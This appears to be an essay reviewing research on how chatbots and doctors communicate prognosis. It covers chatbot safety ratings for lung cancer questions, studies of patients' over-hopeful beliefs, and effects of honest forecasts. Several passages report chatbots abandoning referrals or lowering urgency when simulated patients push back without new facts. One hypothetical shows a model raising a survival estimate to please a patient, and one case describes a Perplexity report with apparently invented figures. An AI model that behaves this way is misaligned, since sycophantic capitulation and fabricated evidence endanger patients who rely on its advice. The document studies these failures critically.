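The woman asks how long she has. The model replies that this depends heavily on how she responds to treatment, names the usual first drug, explains that patients get it every three weeks, and offers to go through the side effects. The reply is accurate and mostly useful, but it doesn't estimate how long she will live. The offer also makes it easiest for her to ask about side effects next, much as the treatment calendar on the Dutch lung cancer ward kept doctors and patients talking about the next appointment.

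Answering a question about survival with a treatment plan is harder to excuse in a chatbot than in a doctor, who may do it to escape a painful silence. Chatbots may have learned the habit from medical writing, or from raters who like practical answers. No one seems to have published a count of how often they do it.

### Five chatbots on lung cancer

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, rated whole answers to questions that patients ask. In April 2026 they typed 53 questions into the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. They asked each question in a new conversation, without follow-up questions. They based the questions on search trends, patient forums and medical guidelines, and covered survival, cancer stage and type, treatment, recurrence,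 and emotional and practical concerns.

Five health professionals, whose backgrounds included lung cancer surgery and cancer nursing, rated the 265 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They classed each answer as safe or unsafe by majority vote, and they agreed closely. They also scored accuracy and empathy from 1 to 5.

| Chatbot | Safe answers (of 53) | Share safe | Median accuracy | Median empathy |
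|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 48 | 90.6% | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| ChatGPT | 42 | 79.2% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Copilot | 41 | 77.4% | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Doubao | 37 | 69.8% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek | 33 | 62.3% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The raters judged 64 answers unsafe in total, or about one in four. The order of the chatbots in the table is less certain than it looks. With 53 questions each, only the gap between Gemini and DeepSeek was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The ranking also applies only to the models tested, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer ones.

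These figures cover more than false reassurance, because the raters could call an answer unsafe for many reasons. These included playing down the need for professional care and causing excessive fear or hopelessness. An answer also failed if it made a definite survival prediction, ignored differences between patients, recommended an unproven therapy, lacked proper guidance on urgent symptoms, or did not mention that AI information should not replace a clinician's advice. "You will live for four years" and "You will be dead by spring" would both count as unsafe, and so might a balanced answer with no disclaimer. The main results give only one total for each chatbot, so we can't tell whether the unsafe answers were mostly too hopeful or too bleak.

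The other columns suggest that the unsafe label reflects something besides factual errors. Copilot was nearly as accurate as Gemini but had more than twice as many unsafe answers. Doubao was the least accurate of the five but had fewer unsafe answers than DeepSeek.

A vague answer might also pass. Jiang and colleagues expected a good answer to acknowledge uncertainty, name the factors that affect survival, avoid definite predictions about an individual and send the patient to a clinician. An answer could do all of that without giving the median survival. Leaving it out is sensible when a patient types a short question without saying what stage her cancer is, but less helpful when she has supplied her whole scan report and wants to know roughly how long she has.

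Gemini had the highest scores for both accuracy and empathy, so an answer about lung cancer can be kind without being less accurate. But the chatbots are finished products that differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, which the training experiments were meant to do. No patients rated the answers, and they might have disagreed with the professionals about which ones were kind.

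### Giving way over a conversation

Jiang and colleagues asked each question only once, which a worried person rarely does. Suppose the woman has received a clear answer of eight months. She writes that her neighbour had the same cancer and is still gardening six years later, and the model replies that everyone is different. She says her family thinks doctors always paint the worst picture, and the model adds that the published figures may be out of date. When she tells it to stop being so negative, it answers that she can reasonably plan in years, although she has given it no new information about her illness.

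A model should change its forecast when a patient provides relevant medical information. If the patient had said that her tumour carried a mutation for which there was an effective drug, the model would have been wrong to keep its forecast of eight months. To measure how much a patient's attitude alone shifts the forecast, researchers therefore have to keep the medical facts fixed while the attitude changes.

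*Consumer AI chatbots validate patient denial and abandon specialist referral for obstructive sleep apnoea* is a conference abstract based on 700 simulated conversations. Deeban Ratneswaran, a research fellow at Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust in London, and colleagues presented it at the European Respiratory Society's congress in Barcelona. The press reported the work widely in September 2026, but the researchers do not seem to have published a full paper yet. epocrates' *AI chatbots cave under pressure on sleep apnea advice* (2026) and RT, a trade magazine for respiratory therapists, describe the method and main results.

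People with obstructive sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing while they sleep. The condition raises the risk of heart disease and stroke, and it can make people fall asleep while driving. In one study, researchers wrote seven fictional cases, all serious enough under clinical guidelines to warrant referral for a sleep study. They tested each case on the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. The simulated patient cooperated in half of the conversations. In the other half, he played down his symptoms and resisted seeing a specialist.

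The chatbots recommended a specialist assessment in all 350 conversations with cooperative patients. With reluctant patients, they kept to this advice in 225 of 350 conversations (64 per cent), with rates for individual chatbots ranging from 56 to 86 per cent. RT reports that in a quarter to a half of the conversations with reluctant patients, the chatbots offered lifestyle tips instead of a referral.

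The chatbots were least likely to keep advising a referral in some of the most dangerous cases. They did so in only 22 per cent of the conversations about a textbook severe case, and in 32 per cent of those about a man who had already fallen asleep while driving. When they dropped the referral in cases with a driving risk, they usually didn't mention the danger. A chatbot can accept that a man won't see a specialist this month and still tell him that he should see one and shouldn't drive until he has.

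According to epocrates, the models never overestimated risk, and every error was in the direction of agreeing with the patient. The design left little room for other errors, so this is not strong evidence of a lean towards reassurance. Every patient needed a referral, so a chatbot could not go wrong by recommending one, and the simulated patients pushed only for reassurance. A test for symmetry would add patients with trivial symptoms who insist that they are seriously ill, to see whether the chatbots frighten them as readily as they reassure the others. The reports also don't compare the chatbots with doctors, who sometimes let reluctant patients put off tests too.

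The 350 successes with cooperative patients show that the chatbots could recognise who needed a referral, so the failures came from how they handled disagreement. This fits the tendency to back down that Yao and colleagues found in post-trained models, although these conversations can't show which stage of training was responsible.

Other tests suggest the problem isn't limited to sleep apnoea. *SIM-UT* (2026) reports about 5,000 simulated turns with chatbots that judge how urgently a patient needs care, run on several models, including ChatGPT, Claude and the medically trained MedGemma. The chatbots typically chose the right level of urgency at first, then lowered it when users played down their symptoms without giving any new clinical information. This happened with bleeding in pregnancy, a baby moving less in the womb, and suspected meningitis in a child. People may play down such symptoms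 for reasons such as fear, cost or trouble getting to a clinic, and a chatbot could ask about those reasons instead of lowering its estimate of the danger.

Patients can press a chatbot for reassurance in quite ordinary ways. *MedPRESS* (2026), a set of scripted conversations for testing models, includes a person who has noticed a sudden change that might be a sign of a stroke. Over five messages he says that he has been through this before and was fine, that the people around him wouldn't rush to hospital, and that articles and videos recommend handling it at home. Finally he demands to be told that he can wait for a routine appointment if he feels mostly normal again. The script's safety rule calls for emergency care even if the symptoms improve, so feeling better shouldn't change the model's answer, although it sounds like new information.

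Someone other than the patient can have a similar effect. eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* describes a study of OpenAI's health product in which the tool was much more likely to suggest less urgent care in borderline cases when friends or relatives in the scenario played down the symptoms. OpenAI replied that the study relied on single prompts, whereas the product is meant for continuing conversations in which people can add context. Conversation can supply missing details, but in the sleep apnoea study and *SIM-UT*, continuing the conversation weakened the good advice.

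All these tests concern advice on whether to seek care. None measures whether a model will raise a survival estimate from eight months to years when a dying patient pleads with it. Doing so would be at least as easy, because such estimates are uncertain and a model can always give a true reason for doubt.

### Warren Tierney and Joe Riley

Warren Tierney, the man with cancer of the oesophagus, is a former psychologist from Killarney in Ireland. In 2025, when he was 37, he asked ChatGPT about a persistent sore throat and whether he might have cancer, which his father had had. Futurism reports that in screenshots he shared with the *Daily Mail*, the chatbot called cancer "highly unlikely". Storyboard18's *When Chatbots replace Doctors* (2025) quotes another message, in which the chatbot promised, "I will walk with you through every result that comes." In the same message, it acknowledged that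 the results might show cancer.

The screenshots are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but it is harder to say whether its estimate was wrong at the time. Cancer is a rare cause of a sore throat at 37, so "highly unlikely" may have been fair at first, though even an unlikely cancer can be worth checking for. The estimate became much less fair once he had trouble swallowing, which is a warning sign that doctors investigate promptly.

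Tierney infers that the chatbot delayed his diagnosis, but he has also given other reasons for the delay. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that he blamed a "systemic male belief" that he didn't need a doctor, and that he was busy caring for his family. MedBound Times' *A Father Trusted AI Over Doctors* states that he had already been to hospital, where staff sent him home with reflux tablets. If so, medical staff reassured him before ChatGPT did. However, the article wrongly describes him as being from the UK, so it may be unreliable. *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, treats the chatbot as a direct cause of the delay, but an AI system wrote that judgement, so it adds no evidence.

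Joe Riley's case is better documented. According to The Star, his oncologist recommended starting treatment for his leukaemia in August 2024. At the next visit, Riley was convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare change to a much more aggressive cancer, and that the treatment would make it worse. The oncologist could find no sign of it in his blood tests or scans. Riley therefore refused treatment because of a belief that was more pessimistic than the medical evidence supported, even though he gave his family a hopeful account.

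The following summer, Riley sent the oncologist a report from Perplexity, an AI search engine, to support his decision. His son Ben forwarded it to two specialists whose research it cited, and both encouraged Riley to listen to his doctor. One of them, David Bond, found that the report cited studies only loosely related to its claims, included percentages that seemed invented, and described his research in a way he didn't recognise.

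The report was therefore bad evidence for a decision on which Riley's life depended. But it came to light months after he had formed the belief, so it can't show where the belief came from. He regularly asked several AI tools about his cancer, and one of them may have suggested Richter's transformation. He may also have thought of it himself and then looked for support. He often read the papers the tools cited, and decades of chronic illness had made him sceptical of doctors long before he used a chatbot.

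Riley agreed to treatment only when his health was failing, and he was soon too frail to continue. He died in December 2025, and leukaemia was one of the official causes. His son Ben wrote that he wanted a public record of how AI had harmed his father, but he also wrote, "I don't think AI killed my father." Riley might have refused treatment anyway.

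## Why people hear more hope than they were given

A patient can receive an accurate, clearly worded prognosis and still believe something more hopeful. Most of what we know about this comes from studies of cancer patients in early drug trials and relatives of people in intensive care. In both groups, misunderstanding explains only part of the excess hope.

### Taking research for treatment

In 1982 Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz coined the term "therapeutic misconception" for a mistake they had found in interviews with psychiatric patients in clinical trials. According to *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007), the trials assigned treatments at random, included groups that got a placebo or no treatment, and kept doctors and patients from knowing who was taking what. Many participants nevertheless believed they were getting a particular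 medication because it was best for them.

Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception* recounts Appelbaum's interview with a 25-year-old woman in a trial that compared two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She explained the trial's purpose, described all three groups and correctly defined random assignment as a lottery. But when asked how her own medication would be selected, she said she had no idea, and added, "I hope it isn't by chance." She understood the method but didn't apply it to herself, and eventually decided that this trial didn't use a lottery.

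In *False hopes and best data*, Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues (1987) found that such cases were common. Even people who understood randomisation and placebos often expected to receive the treatment most likely to help them. According to Psychiatric News, 60 per cent of the 88 participants were unaware of random assignment, and 44 per cent did not realise that they might get a placebo. Half thought their doctor would adjust the dose to suit them. A doctor would do that in ordinary care, but a trial's protocol usually fixes the dose and schedule in advance so that the results can be compared.

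Researchers then disagreed for years about what counted as a therapeutic misconception. At a workshop in 2005, Henderson and colleagues considered a survey question about whether a study's purpose was to help its participants, future patients or both. They agreed that "only the participants" was wrong but disagreed about which of the other two answers was right. They compromised by saying that people have the misconception if they don't understand that the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalisable knowledge, whether or not participants also benefit. Henderson and colleagues also listed differences between research and care that participants should know about: some tests serve only the research, the risks and benefits are often less certain than in standard treatment, a strict protocol governs the dose, and the doctor is also an investigator.

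Doctors can share the confusion. In one survey that Henderson and colleagues cite, a fifth of American oncologists said the main societal purpose of research was to give participants state-of-the-art therapy.

Appelbaum, Lidz and their collaborators published a ten-item scale for the misconception in 2012. About half of the trial participants they tested showed it in some form. Only 15 per cent misunderstood the purpose of the study, but 24.5 per cent thought the study would fit treatment to their individual needs, and 35 per cent misjudged how far researchers put participants' benefit first.

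A better explanation can reduce the misconception. In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) asked 154 patients to consider joining a hypothetical trial, and showed about half of them a video explaining why trials use placebos, random assignment and blinding. Those who saw the video averaged 26.4 on the therapeutic misconception scale, which runs from 10 to 50, modestly lower than the others' average of 30.9. The two groups were about equally willing to join. People may reason differently about a real trial when they have no other treatment left.

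### One patient, three errors

Suppose the woman whose cancer has a median survival of eight months has run out of standard treatments and joins a phase 1 trial. Researchers use such trials to find the highest dose of a new drug that people can tolerate. The first few participants get a low dose, the next few a higher one, and so on until the side effects become too severe. Her doctor tells her that about 5 in 100 participants in similar trials have benefited.

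She could now make any of three mistakes, or none. *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research* (Horng and Grady, 2003) separates the therapeutic misconception from therapeutic misestimation, which is a wrong estimate of the chance of benefit or harm. The third mistake is unrealistic optimism, which here means believing, without good reason, that one's own chances are better than those of other people in the same position. The table gives her answers to three questions in each case, using the figures of 5 and 30 per cent from Horng and Grady's examples.

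| Her state of mind | How will the trial set your dose? | How many in 100 participants will benefit? | What is your own chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic misconception | By what is best for me | 5 | 5% |
| Therapeutic misestimation | By the protocol | 30 | 30% |
| Unrealistic optimism | By the protocol | 5 | 30% |
| Hope without error | By the protocol | 5 | 5%, and I hope to be one of them |

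Researchers who asked only the last question could not tell misestimation from unrealistic optimism, and would miss the misconception. A person can make several of these mistakes at once, and one can lead to another. For example, a patient who thinks the doctors will choose the best dose for her has a reason to expect a better result.

The remedies also differ. If a patient has misjudged her prognosis, the doctor can repeat the figure or present it another way. That won't help a patient who knows the figure but thinks she is an exception.

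Horng and Grady consider the misconception the more serious error because the patient is agreeing to something other than what will happen to her. They would tolerate it only in some cases, such as a late-stage trial that closely resembles ordinary care. How much a misestimation matters depends on its size and on what is at stake for the person. Their example is a cellist who thinks a drug has a 10 per cent chance of damaging his hearing when the real chance is 90 per cent.

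The evidence for unrealistic optimism comes mainly from Lynn Jansen, an ethicist, and her colleagues. They gave questionnaires to 72 people in early-phase cancer trials around New York. The ASCO Post's *‘Unrealistic Optimism’ Poses Ethical Challenges, May Affect Informed Consent Process* lists the five questions, which asked participants to compare their chances with those of others in the same trial. On average, participants thought they were more likely than the others to have their cancer controlled by the trial drug and to get some health benefit from it, and less likely to have a health problem from it. They showed no significant bias about being cured by either the trial drug or existing drugs.

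According to The Hastings Center's *Unrealistic Optimism Appears Common in Early Cancer Trials* (2011), 72 per cent of these participants understood that the trial was meant to advance knowledge and not necessarily to help them. Those who misunderstood this were not significantly more prone to unrealistic optimism. A study of 72 people could easily miss a moderate link, but *The Impact of Unrealistic Optimism on Informed Consent in Early-Phase Oncology Trials* reports the same result for 171 participants. In that study, participants who were more unrealistically optimistic appreciated the risks and benefits of taking part less well.

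The comparative method can't show that any particular patient is wrong, because she may be younger and fitter than the others and have good reason to expect a better-than-average outcome. But the patients in a group can't all have better chances than the group's average, so a consistent tendency to rate their own chances above it suggests that some of them are mistaken.

Even that inference can fail. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) argue that statistical artefacts can make unbiased people look optimistic, and they found no remaining optimism in five studies that controlled for these artefacts. Suppose 10 people in 100 carry a gene that makes a disease almost certain, the rest are almost safe, and everyone knows which group they are in. Ninety people will truthfully say their risk is below average. For a rare good outcome, most people should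 instead say their chances are below average. Benefit from a phase 1 drug is rare, so this artefact would tend to make Jansen's participants look pessimistic, and it probably doesn't explain why they looked hopeful.

### How relatives hear a grim forecast

In intensive care the patient is often unconscious, so a relative has to decide about treatment. In 2012 Lucas Zier, Douglas White and colleagues published an experiment on how such relatives interpret what a doctor says. They recruited 80 relatives of patients in San Francisco hospitals and gave them 16 statements about survival, some in numbers and some in words. The relatives marked, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, the chance of survival they thought each statement meant. The statements described a hypothetical patient, not their own relative, as the geriatrics and palliative care blog GeriPal points out.

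The relatives interpreted good news more accurately than bad news. Their median interpretation of "90% chance of surviving" was 90 per cent, and the middle half of answers ran from 90 to 95. For "5% chance of surviving", the median was 15 per cent, and the middle half ran from 5 to 40. Many people took the 5 per cent figure roughly as stated, but at least a quarter interpreted it as 40 per cent or more.

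The relatives' errors suggest that they resisted bad news in particular. Carelessness could explain some of their overestimates of "5%", which leaves far more room to err upwards than downwards. But carelessness should also have led them to underestimate "90%", which they rarely did.

Zier and colleagues interviewed 15 relatives whose answers had become more hopeful as the statements became grimmer. The two main explanations were that the relatives felt a need to express optimism when the outlook was poor, and that they believed a patient might have qualities the doctor didn't know about. The second is odd because the patient in the experiment was imaginary, so the relatives couldn't have known about any such qualities either. They may have been thinking of their own relative when they marked the scale.

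Alex Smith, the doctor who wrote the GeriPal commentary, suspects that a single number can't capture what these relatives believed. He recalls the palliative care specialist Susan Block teaching that dying patients and their families sometimes believe contradictory things at once, hoping for survival most of the time while recognising at some level that death is coming.

The doctor's wording also contributes. *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis* describes a randomised trial with 302 relatives of people who had a severe lung disease and needed oxygen at home. They watched videos in which an intensive care doctor who expected the patient to die was asked what was most likely to happen. Viewers thought the doctor was more optimistic when he answered indirectly or redirected the conversation than when he answered directly. A chatbot that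 responds to a question about survival with a treatment plan may have the same effect, because the reader can take the missing answer as a sign that the news isn't too bad.

### Misunderstanding and disagreement

A relative who is more hopeful than the doctor may have misunderstood the doctor's forecast, or may have understood it and disagreed. In *Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis* (2016), White, Ernecoff and colleagues sought to distinguish these explanations by studying 174 patients in four San Francisco intensive care units, all on ventilators and at high risk of death. On the fifth day of ventilation, the doctor estimated the patient's chance of leaving hospital alive. Within an hour, the relatives gave their own estimate and then guessed the doctor's.

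Suppose a doctor puts a patient's chance of survival at 20 per cent. The patient's daughter guesses that the doctor would say 40 per cent, but she thinks the real chance is 70 per cent. Of the 50 points between her estimate and the doctor's, 20 come from misunderstanding and 30 from a difference in belief.

The researchers defined discordance as a gap of at least 20 points between the relative's and the doctor's estimates, and found it for 122 of the 229 relatives (53 per cent). Of these, 98 were more hopeful than the doctor and 24 were less hopeful. In 65 cases, the relative both misunderstood the doctor's view and held a different belief. Another 38 cases involved only misunderstanding and 7 only a difference in belief, while data were missing for 12. So among the relatives with complete data, almost all had misjudged the doctor's view, and about two-thirds knowingly disagreed with what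 they thought it was.

These counts don't show which cause did more to widen the gap. The overall gap had to reach 20 points, but a difference of any size counted as misunderstanding or as a difference in belief. A daughter who misjudged the doctor's estimate by 2 points and disagreed with him by 40 would count under both. Only 80 per cent of relatives recalled a conversation about prognosis, so "misunderstanding" also includes guesses by relatives who had never heard a forecast.

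The study measured relatives' hope against the doctors' estimates, which could have been wrong. Both groups predicted survival much better than chance, with doctors scoring 0.83 and relatives 0.74, where guessing would score 0.5. But the score reflects only how well each group ranked patients by their chance of survival, so it doesn't show whether either group was too hopeful overall. The doctors may also have had an advantage, because 66 of the 75 patients who died in hospital died after life support was withdrawn. A doctor who expects a patient to die may recommend withdrawal, which would make the forecast come true.

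### What a high number can mean

A high stated expectation is not always a mistaken belief. White and colleagues showed the relatives their own answers and asked them to explain any difference between those answers and what they thought the doctor believed. Of the 71 interviewed relatives who were more hopeful than the doctor, 34 said they needed to keep up hope for the patient's sake or their own, 24 said the patient had strengths the doctor didn't know about, and 19 cited their religious beliefs.

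One relative worried that "if I circle 50%, then it may come true", and felt that choosing that figure would hold back positive energy from their father. This answer reflects loyalty more than an estimate of probability. Some of the gloomier relatives also chose a number for a purpose, which was to keep their expectations low so that a death would hurt less.

Trial participants reason in similar ways. In *The culture of faith and hope*, Sulmasy, Astrow and colleagues (2010) interviewed 45 people in early cancer trials about why they expected so much more benefit than past results would justify. White and colleagues report that 36 of them said staying optimistic would improve their outcome. These patients may have named a high figure as part of their effort to get well. But their explanation depends on the factual claim that optimism helps to control cancer, which could be false even if they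 understand everything else about the trial.

The wording of surveys adds to the confusion. In *Cognitive interviews guide design of a new CAM patient expectations questionnaire*, a paper on complementary medicine, one participant asked, "Expect, is that like another word for hope?" The participant had little idea what to expect but a lot of hope, and was using "expect" to mean "hope". A researcher who recorded that answer as a forecast would wrongly conclude that the participant had an optimism bias.

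Kevin Weinfurt, a psychologist who studied participants in early cancer trials, told Duke Health that high expectations are not always "clear signs of poor understanding". He suggests in The ASCO Post's *Patient Expectations of Benefit in Early-phase Trials* making sure patients plan for every possible outcome instead of discouraging them from expressing hope. These plans can also help show what patients believe. A man who gives his wife an 80 per cent chance of survival, then calls their children home to say goodbye, has probably understood the doctor. If he tells the children there is no need to hurry, he may mean the 80 per cent as a real forecast.

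Jimmie Holland, a psychiatrist who worked with cancer patients, told The ASCO Post that people facing tremendous odds normally alter what they hear to maintain hope, and that calling this unrealistic makes it sound like an aberration. But patients can still be wrong about their chances even if the error is normal and helps them cope. Unrealistic optimism is linked to a poorer grasp of risks and benefits, which suggests that some patients believe the high number they give.

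### Taking a chatbot for a carer

In *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023) extend the therapeutic misconception to mental health chatbots. They imagine Jane, who loses her job and can't easily afford weekly therapy. Her therapist suggests a ten-dollar-a-month chatbot that tracks her mood, offers cognitive behavioural therapy exercises and alerts the therapist if she gets much worse. Jane feels better and tells the chatbot things she never told her therapist. When she later has suicidal thoughts, it gives her exercises and helpline numbers and alerts the therapist, as its makers intended. Jane is disappointed that it couldn't care for her properly.

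Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon give four sources of such misconceptions: marketing, the bond a user forms with the chatbot, biased training, and a false sense of managing alone. Their best examples concern the first two. The website of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, said the product should not replace clinical care but also promoted it as an answer to waiting lists. In one study, users described Woebot as "a real person that showed concern", although it had reminded them that it wasn't a person.

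Jane's mistake is mainly what Horng and Grady call a misestimation. Her therapist had told her what the chatbot was for, but she overestimated what it could do. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon suggest that she may also have taken it for a replacement therapist, but they define the misconception largely as overestimating a chatbot's abilities. A mistake about whose interests the product serves would be closer to the trial participants' error. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon touch on this when they warn that trusting users may overlook a company's interest in selling their data or using it to train other systems.

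This second mistake is easier to make with a general-purpose chatbot, because no therapist has explained its role to the user. When ChatGPT promised to walk Warren Tierney through every result, it sounded like a doctor taking on a patient. A user who believes such a promise may assume that the chatbot is monitoring her case and would warn her if the outlook changed. She could then take its silence about dying as good news, when it had only answered her questions.

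Later evidence that users make either mistake is thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only two articles that mentioned therapeutic misconception. It suggests that simulated empathy, and labels such as "compassionate", may lead users to overrate a chatbot's abilities. *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges* also found a belief about ability: some students thought AI could offer therapy like a human professional's because it could generate more suitable advice. No study seems to have measured the misconception in chatbot users with anything like the 2012 scale, or tested whether it makes people more hopeful about an illness.

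The analogy with research participants also fails in several ways. A trial's defining purpose can conflict with a participant's care, and researchers can check her beliefs against a written protocol. If she thinks the doctor will adjust her dose and the protocol forbids it, she is wrong. A chatbot's developer wants to make money, attract users and be useful to them, so a user who thinks the product is meant to help her is partly right. A chatbot can also adapt its answers to her, which a fixed protocol would not allow.

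Before a trial begins, someone also has to explain it and ask for the participant's consent, which gives researchers a chance to find out what she has misunderstood. A chatbot user can start typing without that conversation. A trial participant is also usually under the care of a doctor who has duties to her as a patient, even when that doctor is an investigator in the trial. A chatbot user may have no such doctor, so the same false sense of being cared for could leave her with less protection.

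The original concept fits more closely when a company tests a new version of a chatbot on some of its users, as OpenAI did before it released the flattering GPT-4o update. These users get the new version because the company wants to see how people respond to it. If one of them asks about her cancer and assumes that someone chose this version because it would give her the best answer, she is making much the same mistake as the woman who hoped her medication wouldn't depend on chance.

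## What honest and over-hopeful forecasts do to people

A woman who expects to live for years rather than months may choose a harsher treatment, or put off writing a will and talking to her children. If she is wrong, she may not get another chance. But many doctors fear that an honest forecast would take away her hope and make her last months miserable. Researchers have looked for both kinds of harm, mostly in cancer patients and the people who care for them.

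### What over-hopeful patients choose

Before leading the 2012 survey of chemotherapy patients, Jane Weeks studied how patients' forecasts relate to their choices. For *Relationship Between Cancer Patients' Predictions of Prognosis and Their Treatment Preferences* (1998), Weeks, Cook and colleagues asked 917 people in hospital with advanced lung or colon cancer how likely they were to live six months, and whether they would prefer treatment to extend life or to relieve pain and discomfort. Patients overestimated their chances, while their doctors' estimates were fairly accurate.

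Patients who thought they would live at least six months had 2.6 times the odds of preferring life-extending treatment, compared with those who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of dying sooner. For example, if 40 per cent of the less hopeful patients wanted such treatment, about 63 per cent of the more hopeful ones would. Patients who preferred life-extending treatment were more likely to get aggressive care, but they lived no longer than the others once Weeks and colleagues allowed for how ill they were.

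An American project called Coping with Cancer followed people with advanced cancer until they died, so researchers could see what care they received. In 2008 Wright and colleagues reported on 332 of these patients, half of whom died within about four months of joining. At the start, 123 said they had discussed with their doctors the care they would want if they were dying. The table gives the unadjusted percentages for patients who did and did not report this discussion. All four differences remained statistically significant after adjustment.

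| Care in the last week of life | Had discussed their wishes | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Admission to intensive care | 4.1% | 12.4% |
| Ventilator | 1.6% | 11.0% |
| Attempted resuscitation | 0.8% | 6.7% |
| More than a week in hospice care | 65.6% | 44.5% |

Patients who received less intensive treatment also seem to have had better deaths. Caregivers rated the patient's last week of life at 6.4 out of 10 on average if the patient had none of the aggressive treatments, and at 4.6 if the patient had three or more. Caregivers of patients who had any of these treatments later had about 3.4 times the odds of major depression, but that figure is very uncertain. The data fit anything from a slight increase to a tenfold one.

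### Why the choices may have other causes

These studies don't show that over-hopeful beliefs caused the choices. Weeks and colleagues asked about beliefs and preferences at the same time, so the preferences could have shaped the beliefs. A man with cancer who has already decided on more treatment may convince himself that his odds are good.

A woman who has always wanted to die at home is more likely to raise the subject with her doctor and to refuse a ventilator, so she might have refused it without the conversation. Her doctor may also tend to refer patients to hospice early, whether or not they have discussed dying.

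In the study by Wright and colleagues, the patients who had discussed their wishes were sicker and died sooner, after a median of 95 days, compared with 154 for the others. The researchers gave some patients more weight in the analysis than others so that the two groups matched on physical condition, survival time and several other measures. They also adjusted for whether patients said they preferred comfort to a longer life. But they could not adjust for things they had not measured, such as whether a patient had watched a parent die on a ventilator.

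The interviewers also asked about wishes for care, which a patient can discuss without hearing a forecast. Only 53 per cent of those who had had the conversation accepted that their illness was terminal, though just 29 per cent of the rest did.

Adjusting for other factors can also create a link that the raw figures don't clearly show. In *Prognostic Awareness and Discussions of Incurability*, a study of people with lung cancer, those who understood their prognosis had 0.39 times the odds of preferring life-prolonging treatment as those who didn't, after the researchers adjusted for age, education, depression and other factors. Before adjustment, the figure was 0.63, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

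It is still plausible that beliefs about prognosis affect treatment choices. *What outcomes do studies use to measure the impact of prognostication*, a review of research on people with advanced cancer, reports that some caregivers felt they would not have continued cancer treatment if they had better understood the prognosis. However, people who know how a treatment turned out may overestimate how differently they would have chosen.

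### What patients believe after an honest forecast

In 2015 Enzinger and colleagues used data from Coping with Cancer to study forecasts directly. Of 590 patients, 71 per cent wanted their doctor to tell them how long they had to live, but only 18 per cent recalled hearing an estimate. Their study overlaps with Wright's, so the two are not independent evidence.

Patients who recalled a doctor's estimate of their survival were much more realistic. They expected to live a median of 12 months, compared with 48 months for patients who recalled no estimate. About 10 per cent of them overestimated their survival by more than five years, compared with 35 per cent of the others. But they were still too hopeful on the whole. The median estimate they remembered was 6 months, and half of all the patients whose survival the researchers could trace died within 5.4 months.

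These comparisons leave out almost half the patients, who were unwilling to guess how long they would live. The study also relied on patients' memories. A patient who could not bear her doctor's forecast may have forgotten it and given a hopeful estimate, which would make forecasts look more effective than they were.

Other studies support the finding that disclosure improves understanding. Van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues reviewed 18 studies, including Enzinger's, in *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* (2020). All five that compared disclosure with patients' understanding found that the two went together, although two shared some patients. In one, understanding improved among patients who had recently discussed their prognosis but not among those whose only discussions were less recent, so a single conversation may not be enough.

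### Whether honesty causes lasting distress

Enzinger and colleagues found that patients who recalled hearing a forecast were sadder than the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for age, physical condition and other factors. Sicker patients may be both sadder and more likely to hear a forecast. The two groups were about equally likely to trust their doctors and feel respected by them.

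The study can't rule out serious harm to some patients. The figures in van der Velden and colleagues are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of major depression among patients who recalled a forecast to four times the odds. Wright and colleagues' result was similarly uncertain. Ten of their patients who had discussed their wishes had major depression, as did 12 of the larger group who had not. With so few cases, a study can miss a real difference.

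Some of the studies in the review did find worse mood. In Austria, Rumpold and colleagues let 50 people with advanced lung cancer choose how much to hear. Those who asked for cure rates or life expectancy were more distressed afterwards than those who asked for neither, though they were no more anxious or confused. Because the patients chose for themselves, those who asked may already have been more worried.

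In a study of 86 men with advanced cancer, Cripe and colleagues found that men who reported a full discussion of life expectancy were less depressed than men who reported a brief one or none. Men who thought their prognosis was worse were also more anxious, but only if their oncologists reported a full discussion. A frank conversation might ease depression but add to anxiety, or anxious men might have pressed their doctors for more detail.

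Bad news also has an immediate physical effect. In two experiments in the review, healthy women watched a video of a doctor telling a patient that her cancer was incurable. In one, their skin conductance rose, a sign of arousal, and in the other their heart rhythms changed in a similar direction. Researchers then randomly assigned the women to see the doctor continue with or without reassuring remarks. In the first experiment, women who saw the reassuring version had a faster fall in skin conductance and remembered more of what the doctor said. In the heart rhythm experiment, researchers found no difference in memory.

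People react differently to explicit survival figures. In a Dutch experiment with 104 women, about half of them breast cancer patients or survivors, including survival figures in a video reduced uncertainty and did not increase anxiety on average. But the figures were less helpful for women who habitually seek information about threats, and made them more anxious relative to the other women. These women might also be the most likely to ask a chatbot for another survival figure.

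A few studies suggest that knowing the truth is associated with better mood, but the evidence can be very thin. In *Cancer patients’ awareness of extent of disease*, patients who did not know their prognosis were more often anxious or depressed than those who did. However, only five patients knew their prognosis, one of whom was anxious or depressed, and the link disappeared after adjustment for other factors.

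A woman who learns that she will probably die this year has reason to be sad, but she may still prefer to know. Her sadness alone is not evidence that the doctor should have kept quiet. Whether the distress lasts matters more, and van der Velden and colleagues call for research that follows patients' well-being over time.

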